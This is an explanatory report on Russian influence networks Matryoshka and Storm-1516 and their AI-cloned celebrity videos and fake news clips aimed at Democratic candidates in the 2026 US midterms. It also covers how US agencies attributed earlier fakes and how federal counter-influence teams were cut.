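# Russia's AI deepfake campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections and how US intelligence attributed it

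## Russian election influence before 2026 and the two networks involved

In September 2026, fake videos posted on X showed American film and television stars urging people not to vote for Democrats in the 3 November congressional elections. Within days, researchers linked the videos to a Russian network called Matryoshka. In October, they found another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spreading a fabricated accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. That week, two senior Democrats in Congress said they had received a classified US intelligence report about a Russian online campaign against candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

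Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 in the Senate, so the president's party can lose Congress while the president stays in office. In 2026 Donald Trump's Republicans held both chambers. Polls in mid-September suggested that Democrats had a strong chance of winning the House and that the Senate race was closer, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Trump had promised every adult American $5,000 if Republicans kept both chambers. Officials and researchers say Russia is interested in who sits in Congress mainly because Congress votes on aid to Ukraine.

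### Influence, interference and deepfakes

An influence operation is a covert effort by a foreign state to change what voters think or whether they vote. US intelligence agencies distinguish it from election interference, which means attempts to tamper with the mechanics of voting, such as voter rolls, machines or counts. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, drew this distinction in October 2026. He saw no sign that any foreign country had the ability or the intent to interfere, but he did see "a pretty robust influence environment" (NPR, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, 2026). The 2026 videos were influence by the agencies' definition, though headlines often use "interference" for both.

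A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person to generate speech in their voice from any text. A forger can then add that speech to genuine footage. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes the celebrity clips as real footage with manipulated sound. In face swapping, an actor performs a scene and software replaces the actor's face with someone else's. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that swapped faces are a hallmark of Storm-1516. Face-swapped videos are probably harder to debunk because fact-checkers can often find the original of a re-voiced clip, but there is no earlier genuine footage to find for a staged scene.

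### What US intelligence has found since 2016

In 2016 the best-known Russian actor was the Internet Research Agency, a "troll factory" in St Petersburg that belonged to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024) describes how its staff impersonated Americans and posed as news sources on social media. US intelligence agencies still compare later elections with 2016. When they reviewed the 2022 elections, they knew of no foreign leader who had ordered a "comprehensive, whole-of-government influence campaign" like Russia's in 2016, according to Lillis in *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle in 2022*.

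US intelligence agencies concluded that President Vladimir Putin had authorised operations to influence the 2020 election and that a range of Russian government bodies had carried them out. The operations aimed to denigrate Joe Biden and the Democratic Party, support Trump and undermine public confidence in the election. The agencies had no indication that any foreign actor had tried to alter any technical part of the voting process, from registration to the reporting of results.

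The 2022 elections are the closest precedent for 2026 because they were also midterms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, released a declassified assessment of foreign influence in those elections on 18 December 2023, thirteen months after the vote (ODNI, 2023). Congress had received a classified version earlier. The agencies found that the Russian government had sought to denigrate the Democratic Party, mainly through social media and apparently to weaken support for Ukraine, according to CBS News' *China showed "greater willingness" to influence U.S. midterm elections in 2022*.

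In 2024, while the campaign was still running, US agencies attributed several fake videos to Russia and described a broader effort to raise unfounded questions about the integrity of the election and stoke divisions.

Russia's motives overlapped across these years, but their relative importance changed. The findings on 2020, which predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, centre on Trump, Biden and trust in the vote. By 2022, Ukraine had become the stated reason for attacking Democrats. Russia also seeks to create distrust of elections for its own sake, well beyond the United States. In an assessment of such efforts worldwide, US agencies called the Kremlin the "leading culprit", CBS News reported. Officials added that Russian operations almost always relied on stories already circulating in the target country. Linvill, who is outside government, has reached the same view, telling NPR that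 persuading anyone of anything is hard but reinforcing what people already believe is possible.

### Matryoshka

The name comes from Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists who track pro-Kremlin bots, which are automated social media accounts that pose as people. The group, also called Bot Blocker, exposed the network with the news agency AFP in January 2024. The Insider explains that the group named it after the Russian nesting doll because the accounts pass material through layers of other accounts, which makes the source hard to find.

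At first the network looked like a set of X accounts that pushed anti-Ukrainian fakes at Western journalists. Five months later researchers at CheckFirst and Reset Tech showed that X was only one layer. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024), in *Operation Overload*, gave the whole a new name, which the research company Graphika and others still use for Matryoshka. They collected more than 250 pieces of content from August 2023 to April 2024 and reconstructed the route that each false story takes:

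- The operators post a batch of material on a small cluster of Russian-language Telegram channels. A batch might combine a fake news clip, a photo of graffiti and a screenshot of an invented article, all supporting one story.
- Kremlin-aligned websites, including Russian state media, publish it.
- Accounts on X, some of them hacked or abandoned by their owners, repeat it and ask newsrooms and fact-checkers whether it is true.
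- Supposedly concerned citizens email the same newsrooms from Gmail addresses, with links to the earlier posts.

A journalist who looks into the claim finds it in several places at once and may think it is spreading on its own. The accounts on X approached more than 800 organisations. Twenty organisations handed over 221 of the emails, which contained 175 links to Telegram and 53 to X. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped on the main Western bank holidays, which suggests that they did not come from worried members of the public.

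Atanasova and colleagues argue that the operators alert fact-checkers to their own claims both to use up the fact-checkers' time and to benefit from their reach, since even a debunking repeats the claim to a new audience. The best evidence for this is from February 2024, when a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the emails with an assessment of its claims. The sender wrote back to ask whether the work could be seen "by as many people as possible". One email can't establish the motive of a whole operation, but this reply is hard to explain if the operators only hoped to fool CORRECTIV.

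Matryoshka's clips and images also consistently carry the stolen logos of well-known Western news outlets, so that viewers take them for journalism. Doppelgänger, another pro-Kremlin campaign, built copies of entire news websites and steered readers to them. Matryoshka's operators rely on the clip alone, which makes their fakes easy to produce in bulk.

VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign manipulation of online debate, published its own findings in June 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda campaign*, the agency traced the campaign back to September 2023 and found targets in more than 60 countries, with France a "prime target".

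Attributing an operation means identifying the actor behind it and giving the evidence and level of confidence for that finding. Matryoshka has been attributed only to a country. The evidence for Russia is good, because the material starts on Russian-language channels, passes through Russian state media, follows the Kremlin's line and doubles as propaganda for Russians at home. But neither Antibot4Navalny nor Atanasova and colleagues have tied the network to a particular ministry, intelligence service or company, so who runs it remains an open question.

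### Storm-1516

Linvill's team at Clemson first identified this operation in 2023. Microsoft named it and has since renamed it Neva Flood, though few others have adopted the new name. The operation typically produces staged videos in which a supposed witness or whistleblower accuses a politician of a crime.

The most detailed public study is again French. VIGINUM analysed 77 operations from August 2023 to 5 March 2025 that it attributes to Storm-1516, and its parent body, the SGDSN, published the full report. Thirty-five operations targeted Ukraine and its leaders, and the other 42 targeted Western politicians, Western elections and Russian opposition figures.

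An early case in the SGDSN report is an example of laundering, which means passing a false claim through accounts or sites that seem independent so that its source is hidden. In August 2023 a man presented as an Egyptian journalist claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a five-million-dollar property at an Egyptian resort. In December a new video introduced the man's supposed brother, who said that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered the journalist for the story. Egyptian newspapers, which the operators had probably paid, printed the murder story, and Egypt's interior ministry had to deny it. Clemson's researchers found the story in 35% of all posts on X that mentioned Zelensky over the following 48 hours.

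In 45 of the 77 operations, the first post came from a throwaway account created or bought for the purpose. Since March 2024, the operators have more often used third parties who already have an audience, probably paying them to post. They also use CopyCop, a network of at least 293 fake news sites and other pages run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now lives in Moscow. Dougan denies working for the Russian government. After the first post, foreign media spread the story, followed by influencers with large followings, then Russian embassies and state television, and finally people who believe it. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, repeated a false claim that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts with stolen aid money, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarizes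 a Bloomberg investigation.

More than half of the operations in the SGDSN report involved hired performers. One woman who posed as a saleswoman at Cartier in New York was apparently a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The operations had begun using AI by February 2024. That August, a CopyCop site posted a "leaked" phone call in which Barack Obama and a former adviser seemed to implicate themselves in an attempt on Trump's life. VIGINUM judged that the voices were probably synthetic. In October 2024, a video used the face of a real former pupil at Tim Walz's school to accuse Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of sexual assault. The video, one of at least twelve operations against that year's US election, passed five million views on X in less than a day.

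Matryoshka relies on bots and volume, while Storm-1516's operators put more effort into each story and depend on real people to spread it. In Michigan Public's report, Linvill linked this change to an American public already primed to believe in electoral fraud.

Researchers know more about who is behind Storm-1516, though less than headlines suggest. Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, and Linvill has called it "IRA 2.0". The timing is consistent with this, since Prigozhin died in August 2023, the month of Storm-1516's first known operation. VIGINUM thinks parts of his apparatus went on to work for Storm-1516.

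The alleged link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, comes from several accusers:

- The Washington Post reported in October 2024, from documents supplied by a European intelligence service, that a GRU officer named Yury Khoroshenky had financed and coordinated the operation. The officer's unit, 29155, has a record of sabotage and attempted assassination.
- The US Treasury imposed sanctions in December 2024 on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about US candidates. It said that the GRU had coordinated and supported the centre's work.
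- Ukrainian intelligence, which has an obvious stake, says that Unit 29155 paid for the servers and the AI tools, Meduza reports.

VIGINUM partly corroborated this. It found the programme of a 2022 Moscow conference that listed, alongside Dougan, a man with nearly the same name as Khoroshenky as deputy director of the same think tank. Leaked records listed GRU headquarters as Khoroshenky's address. Even so, VIGINUM could not confirm the direct involvement of Khoroshenky or the unit, according to the SGDSN report. The French government was similarly careful when it condemned Russia over the operation. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) describes the people involved as "reportedly" linked to a network in Russia, some of it close to the Russian government. According to a later article, *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*,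 VIGINUM describes Storm-1516 as run by the GRU, which would be a firmer position than the agency took in 2025.

The GRU may not be the only patron. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor for influence campaigns, point to coordination with Putin's Presidential Administration, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*.

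### European elections in 2025 and 2026

Germany's election of 23 February 2025 shows how far ahead Storm-1516's operators plan. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024. CopyCop's operators registered more than a hundred web addresses between 19 November and 5 January, and were using the first of them by 6 December. VSquare reported that many of the sites mixed false stories with AI-written text modelled on right-wing German media. Early fakes included accusations of sexual assault against Robert Habeck, the Greens' lead candidate. In February the operators switched to Friedrich Merz, the conservative who later became chancellor, and to false reports that ballots omitted the far-right party AfD or that officials had destroyed votes for it.

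Over the following year, France and Germany became favourite targets. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, counted 30 false claims about the two countries and linked the shift to their stepping in to fund Ukraine as the United States withdrew its funding.

Storm-1516 aimed several dozen items at Hungary's April 2026 election campaign, in which Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost to Péter Magyar. Clemson researchers found that commercial marketing accounts, many with links to Nigeria or elsewhere in Africa, had switched from promotional posts to spreading the operation's stories, probably for pay. At least seven of these accounts later appeared in campaigns against Armenia's government, as described in DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026).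 Fifteen of those campaigns drew 149.5 million views on X but only 175,781 likes, replies and other interactions, or about one for every 850 views. Because 91% of the posts were in English, most Armenian voters were probably not the intended audience.

Matryoshka also operated in the same countries. In August 2026 it targeted Gabriel Attal, a 2027 French presidential candidate, with fake reports imitating major French media, while Storm-1516 spread stories about two other politicians, Édouard Philippe and Raphaël Glucksmann. Lautman writes that French prosecutors opened investigations.

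For Sweden's parliamentary election in September, Matryoshka made videos that imitated AFP, Euronews, Deutsche Welle and Der Spiegel, accused Swedish politicians of ties to paedophiles and financial criminals, and predicted a rigged vote. The operators made much of their material for German elections that month in English and directed it at pro-Trump accounts in the United States, some of which shared it with their many followers. The celebrity videos about the midterms, which carried CNN's logo and called Democrats "pedophiles", appeared on X on 11 and 12 September.

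## How Washington warned voters in 2024 and what was cut before 2026

In the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, two years before the celebrity videos appeared, federal officials publicly blamed Russia for a series of fakes, in two cases within a day. By September 2026, the Trump administration had closed or reduced all four main federal teams working on foreign influence.

### Three attributions in 2024

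Storm-1516's video of a supposed former pupil accusing Tim Walz of sexual assault spread widely in the week of 14 October 2024. On 22 October an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told reporters that Russian "influence actors created and amplified content alleging inappropriate activity" by Walz earlier in his career, according to The Record's *Foreign influence operations will expand before election and linger afterward*. The official said analysts had found several signs of manipulation and clues linking the content to Russian operations. Reporters learned little about these clues except that staged videos of someone speaking straight to the camera were a known tactic.

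Private researchers had already linked the video to Russia. The Associated Press contacted a former employer of the man whose identity the video used, and the employer confirmed that the man on screen was an impostor (Klepper, 2024, *Russian operatives are targeting Tim Walz*). Some researchers also suspected that AI was used, but federal officials would say only that the video showed signs of manipulation.

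On 24 October another video seemed to show someone in Pennsylvania ripping up ballots. The next day ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their election systems, judged in a joint statement that "Russian actors manufactured and amplified" the video (ODNI, 2024). They cited "information available to the IC" (the intelligence community) and the earlier activities of other Russian influence actors, including videos. They added that local election officials had already debunked the content.

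The Georgia video followed on 31 October. In it, a man says he came from Haiti six months earlier, quickly became a citizen and has several state IDs that let him vote for Kamala Harris in more than one county. Some well-known Republicans shared it, according to Defense One's *Russia produced fake video of immigrant election fraud in Georgia, officials say*. Georgia's top election official, Republican Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, called the video false, suggested that Russian troll farms had made it and asked X to take it down. On 1 November the three agencies said that "Russian influence actors manufactured" it, and gave almost word for word the same evidence as for Pennsylvania. In the same statement, which ODNI also published, they blamed Russia for a video accusing someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an American entertainer.

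Neither statement named a group, described technical evidence or gave a level of confidence. "Information available to the IC" could mean an intercepted message or little more than outside researchers' work. Voters therefore had to take the agencies' word that Russia was responsible, although officials in Pennsylvania and Georgia had already said the videos were fake.

ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress created in 2022, coordinated the intelligence agencies' work behind these statements. A group of experts from across the government weighed the evidence and met six times in the week before the Walz briefing. CISA set up a war room to swap intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

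CNN (2026) reported that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, also ran a secret hacking campaign against Russian companies involved in influence operations. In one case, its operatives planned to knock out servers in a European country. One source said the effort slowed the Russians down, though they kept producing content until Election Day.

### What the administration closed or reduced

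On 5 February 2025, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The FBI had formed it in 2017, during Trump's first term, to investigate covert foreign campaigns and share its findings with state officials and social media companies. NBC Connecticut found the order on the fourth page of one of 14 memos. Bondi said she wanted to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

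The memo also narrowed the use of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing political work for foreign interests to register. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges under it only for conduct similar to traditional espionage, according to the legal site fara.us. In 2024 they had used the act against two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT over a scheme that paid right-wing influencers millions of dollars.

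The same month, CISA put 17 election staff on leave, including ten regional specialists it had hired before the 2024 election, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Places Election Security Staffers on Leave* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, confirmed the agency had sidelined people who worked on foreign influence operations and disinformation. CBS News reported that Bridget Bean, CISA's acting director, wrote in a memo that the agency had to focus "exclusively" on its cyber and physical security mission.

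In a letter to Congress on 4 March, CISA (2025) said it had paused all election security activities until it finished an internal review, and had ended funding for a centre through which election offices shared warnings of attacks. It promised that state and local officials would still receive threat information. Six months later, Senators Padilla and Warner (2025) complained that the agency had not disclosed its assessment to Congress or the public. CISA eventually lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce. It was largely absent from the November 2025 state elections, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

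In December 2024, before Trump took office, Congress failed to extend funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, according to Lawfare. On 16 April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office. Rubio accused it of spending public money to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", according to The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation*. Elections were only part of the office's work, so its closure probably mattered less for the midterms than the other cuts.

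On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center as part of a reorganisation that she said would nearly halve the size of her office (ODNI). The centre's main duties went to the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments drawing on all the intelligence agencies, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* argued that the centre was redundant because both bodies already monitored foreign influence. It put the saving at $7 million or more a year, about 1% of what ODNI expected to save from the whole reorganisation.

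The law allowed the centre to continue until the end of 2028. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name" and disputed that it was redundant, according to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*.

### The dispute over censorship

The administration's main charge was that work against foreign influence had led to the censorship of Americans. In its letter to Congress, CISA cited Trump's executive order against "federal censorship" as the basis for its review. Republicans in Congress agreed with the charge. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the Global Engagement Center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

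The strongest support for the charge comes from the government's dealings with social media companies. During the pandemic and before the 2020 election, CISA regularly alerted the companies to posts it considered false, including some by Americans. Many of the posts concerned COVID vaccines or Trump's baseless claims of election fraud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA staff focused on disinformation and influence operations put on leave* (2025). CISA cut back these contacts after a lawsuit that began in Missouri. The Supreme Court sided with the Biden administration in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment.

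Some of the administration's other evidence is weaker. Gabbard's office accused "the previous administration" of using the centre and its predecessors to censor political opponents. Its example was the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which Twitter removed after intelligence officials had been in touch with the company. But that happened in October 2020, when Trump was president. ASIS International reported that Rubio gave no evidence for the charge against the State Department's office.

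Brandon Wales, a former executive director of CISA, denied to lawmakers that the agency had censored Americans. He said disinformation work accounted for about $2 million of its $3 billion budget. Just Security responded to the suggestion of partisanship by noting that the Foreign Malign Influence Center had taken care in 2024 to explain that Iran wanted to damage Trump's candidacy.

In the 2024 joint statements, the agencies told voters where a video had come from and did not ask any platform to remove it, so public attributions like these are also hard to see as censorship. The request that X take down the Georgia video came from Raffensperger, a Republican elected by the state's voters. An administration worried about pressure on social media companies could have ended contacts with them and kept the public warnings.

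Critics also argued that splitting up the work would make it less effective. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes the result at ODNI as "fragmentation". Later events lend some support to this criticism. For months it was unclear whether anyone was serving as election threats executive, the official who leads the intelligence agencies' work on elections. The agencies' annual assessment of worldwide threats left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026).

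### Federal and state officials before the midterms

In spring 2026 Gabbard gave the post jointly to Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi. They told congressional aides that ODNI would follow the existing framework for notifications about foreign interference, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. ODNI's spokeswoman said its briefings were "on par" with those of earlier election years. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, asked how a finding would reach local election officials now that the administration had "decimated CISA". Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, defended Gabbard but agreed that the threat was serious. He thought foreign states could have "significant influence" on contests in a single state or congressional district.

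Raffensperger counted 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Steve Simon, Minnesota's Democratic secretary of state, said states had found replacements for almost all the lost services except intelligence briefings, which they could not "just go to a store and buy". Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms to test its systems for weaknesses, but those firms could not tell the state what US intelligence agencies had learned about a Russian video.

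Republican secretaries of state, including Raffensperger, disagreed about the lack of federal support. Missouri's Denny Hoskins told NOTUS that it was no cause for concern. West Virginia's Kris Warner said some of CISA's help had never stopped, though the state had hired one of the agency's departing election advisers. Homeland Security said that CISA was committed to providing timely intelligence on cyber threats and that its budget under Biden had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering".

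The administration tried to revive some of the help in August. Nissenbaum (2026) reported in *‘I don’t trust you’* that Democratic election officials criticised Homeland Security's weak support on a call with state leaders. CISA then published a 13-page election security plan on 24 September, more than a month later than Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised. The plan covered hacking, insider threats and bomb threats but mentioned no specific threat from Russia, China or Iran in 2026, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). It came out less than two weeks after the first celebrity videos. "For them to come in five weeks before the election, yeah, nice effort," said Cisco Aguilar, Nevada's Democratic secretary of state. Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, but officials warned that staff cuts had damaged relationships and left smaller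 jurisdictions with fewer resources, according to DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026).

Members of Congress fared better than the states that autumn. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that when Warner and Himes disclosed the intelligence finding about Russia on 21 October, they also said access had improved under Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence.

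Communication between the government and companies had worsened in both directions. In January, Votebeat (2026) found that election technology companies were pulling back from sharing sensitive information with CISA. By mid-October, states and industry were reporting less help from the federal government, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026). Sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) also described cooperation weakening just as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. On 19 October, Mannix (2026) reported in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* that some election officials feared Trump had compromised CISA itself.

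## September 2026: the fake celebrity videos

On 11 and 12 September 2026, accounts in the Matryoshka network published at least eight posts on X about the midterms, each containing two videos. Antibot4Navalny gave details of the 16 videos to The Insider. The Insider obtained links to the original posts but did not publish them, to avoid spreading the clips. In each video, a well-known American seems to explain, under CNN's logo, why viewers should not vote for Democrats on 3 November. None of the people shown said these things, and the accusations against Democrats are false.

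### The sixteen clips

The Insider named nine of the celebrities, all of them actors: Julia Roberts and her brother Eric Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Lea Thompson, Alyson Hannigan, Jeri Ryan, Ed Begley Jr. and Melora Hardin. Apart from Julia Roberts and Parker, they are familiar faces more than major stars. *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate* (Greenfield, 2026), a column mocking an early American news report about the clips, called the choice of actors "on the obscure side". Using lesser-known actors may have suited the operators. Many viewers would recognise Lloyd from *Back to the Future* without knowing his politics, so a sudden change in his views would not seem strange.

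The operators put the CNN logo in the top left corner and added two hashtags, #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. The second was also the name of a campaign that viewers could supposedly join. The Insider's original Russian report, *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), notes that CNN has a reputation for favouring Democrats. The logo could therefore make an attack on the party look like criticism from its own side.

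Most of the clips share a script in which the speaker says they have "learned something" about the Democrats so disturbing that they can no longer vote for the party. A disappointed supporter is probably more persuasive to a Democratic voter than a declared opponent. The accusations include child abuse, corruption, promoting hormone therapy, encouraging people to reject family and faith, and supporting "the Zelensky regime". Every clip ends with an appeal to share it and not to support Democratic candidates.

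According to Greenfield, the news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, reported that the actors were telling people to "vote Republican". Greenfield objected that none of the videos seemed to do that, and The Insider's description supports this. A Democrat who believed the clips only had to stay at home, which is a smaller step than voting Republican.

Matryoshka's operators had used much of this formula against Germany only days earlier. Lautman says they attacked a German-Ukrainian plan to build 5,000 long-range drones, using fake video reports in the style of the Financial Times, Bloomberg, Politico and others. One falsely accused Chancellor Friedrich Merz of stealing €700 million meant for Ukraine. Each video urged people to send it to family and friends "by any means". For the midterms, the operators added celebrities and kept the stolen logos, the corruption accusations and the closing appeal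 to share the video.

### The false claim about Roy Cooper

Some of the 16 clips attacked individual candidates. One accused Roy Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina who was running for the Senate there, of calling for "another 12 to 15 million immigrants" for the sake of cheap groceries. In the Russian version of The Insider's report, the accusation is only that he wanted to bring in 15 million more migrants, which is probably a looser paraphrase of the same line.

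The invented remark combines immigration and food prices, two subjects that many voters already worried about. Common estimates of the number of immigrants in the United States without legal status fall in roughly the same range as the remark's figure, so "another 12 to 15 million" suggests doubling that population.

The clip is harder to debunk than an ordinary false quotation because it contains two fabrications. The actor never spoke about Cooper, and Cooper never made the remark. A fact-checker who finds the original footage can show that the actor's words are fake, but a viewer may still think Cooper said something similar.

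Shalev (2026) reports in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* that, besides Cooper, the celebrity clips named Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, and James Talarico, the party's Senate candidate in Texas.

### The start date and the number of videos

Accounts differ on when the campaign began. The Insider reported on the evening of 12 September that all 16 videos had appeared in the previous two days. A Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) dated the first celebrity clips to "early September". Lautman wrote on 16 September that researchers had identified the 16 videos "over the past few weeks".

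The Insider's dates are the most precise, and they come from the group that collected the posts. Lautman's dates are hard to reconcile with them, because both accounts describe 16 videos with the same actors and hashtags. Lautman's "weeks" may just be loose wording. Meduza also says early September, but it links to The Insider's report of 12 September, so Meduza's article adds no independent support for an earlier start. Bloomberg's account is harder to dismiss, because its reporters had another month to look for clips that Antibot4Navalny had missed.

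The timing of the American coverage makes a slightly earlier start plausible. A reader had copied Greenfield's column about the MS NOW report to the discussion site Free Republic by 3 a.m. Pacific time on 12 September. If the first clips went up on the 11th, MS NOW must have learned of them, written its report and published it within about a day. That would be fast, though possible, especially with Antibot4Navalny flagging the posts.

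The 16 videos are a minimum, because they are only the ones that one group of volunteers passed to one news outlet in the campaign's first days. By mid-October, Bloomberg was describing "scores of other clips" with false allegations against Democratic candidates, in addition to the clips of actors and musicians.

### How the operators made the clips

Shalev agrees with Lautman that the clips were real footage with altered sound, and adds that the operators cloned Parker's voice. Actors' voices are easy to clone because decades of films and interviews contain plenty of clear speech for the software to copy.

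The more detailed descriptions of the 16 September clips suggest that they were altered recordings of real people. News reports often called the clips "AI-generated" or "AI-fabricated", which could imply that software had produced the pictures as well as the sound. It is less clear how the operators made the later videos about Senate candidates, which the New York Times called apparently AI-generated. Some may have been entirely synthetic.

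Neither The Insider nor Lautman mentions a flaw in the picture or sound, such as lips out of sync with the words. The clearest signs of forgery were in the content. A single clip might have passed as genuine, but within two days a group of actors with no obvious connection all appeared to make the same confession, under the same logo and with the same hashtags. "The Zelensky regime" is also a standard phrase in Russian state media and an unlikely one for an American sitcom star.

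Greenfield argued that the clips could just as easily have come from "some teenager's overpowered gaming PC". This is a fair point about the technique, since voice cloning is cheap and widely available, and the quality of a clip is almost no evidence of who made it. The case for Russian responsibility depends mainly on the accounts that posted the videos.

Pro-Russian propagandists had exploited American actors before, though with more effort. According to The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda*, Microsoft found seven videos in 2023 that a Russia-aligned group had adapted from sites like Cameo, where celebrities record personal messages for a fee. Someone had apparently asked the actors to plead with a "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. The group used the recordings to portray President Zelensky as a drug addict.

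A similar set of Cameo messages attacked Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. DFRLab's *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova’s president* (2024) names Lindsay Lohan, Dolph Lundgren and Eric Roberts among the actors who delivered them. The first TikTok account to post the video had published more than 200 others, mostly excerpts from Kremlin-aligned talk shows.

Eric Roberts appeared in both campaigns, though in the earlier one he had really spoken to the camera. With Cameo, a propagandist had to pay for each recording and think of a request the actor would accept, and no actor was likely to call Democrats paedophiles for a stranger. Voice cloning let the operators choose any words and produce as many versions as they wanted.

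### Mock news reports about Senate candidates

The campaign soon widened from celebrities to candidates. On 18 September the New York Times reported that the network had released two waves of videos on X and Bluesky in the previous week, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). Some imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and the Times. The false stories were about corruption, antisemitism, and gay and transgender rights.

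Torres (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections*, lists nine targets, all of them Democrats:

| State | Candidate |
|---|---|
| Alaska | Mary Peltola |
| Georgia | Jon Ossoff |
| Iowa | Joshua Turek |
| Maine | Troy Jackson |
| Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed |
| New Hampshire | Chris Pappas |
| North Carolina | Roy Cooper |
| Ohio | Sherrod Brown |
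| Texas | James Talarico |

Republicans held six of these seats before the election, and Democrats held those in Georgia, Michigan and New Hampshire. An American newspaper's list of races to watch would have been similar. Whoever chose the targets was following the contest for control of the Senate, even if the clips were crude.

These mock news reports were closer to Matryoshka's usual work than the celebrity confessions were. The confessions used CNN's logo to lend credibility to an actor's accusation, while the mock reports made the accusation seem to come from the news outlet itself. Russian propagandists had been impersonating news outlets more often, and NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* put the increase at 850% in a year.

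One fake combined the two approaches by putting the New York Times name on a video of the actress Jamie Lee Curtis, with subtitles that made her appear to criticise Democratic policies on transgender rights. Curtis is a prominent supporter of transgender people. Torres reports that her publicist denied there was any truth in the video. False subtitles are even easier to make than a cloned voice, and they also work on people who watch with the sound off.

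The move to Bluesky gave the operators a different audience, including many left-leaning Americans and journalists who had joined after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X. An appeal to abandon the Democrats makes more sense among people who might otherwise vote for them, and Matryoshka had long sought journalists' attention.

The "two waves" may not have come after the celebrity clips. Torres places both waves in the week of 14 September, but a week counted back from the Times report begins on 11 September, so the first wave may have included the posts that The Insider described. 24 Канал's *Россия распространяет фейковые видео с участием знаменитостей, чтобы сорвать выборы в США* (2026), another summary of the Times report, refers to several waves.

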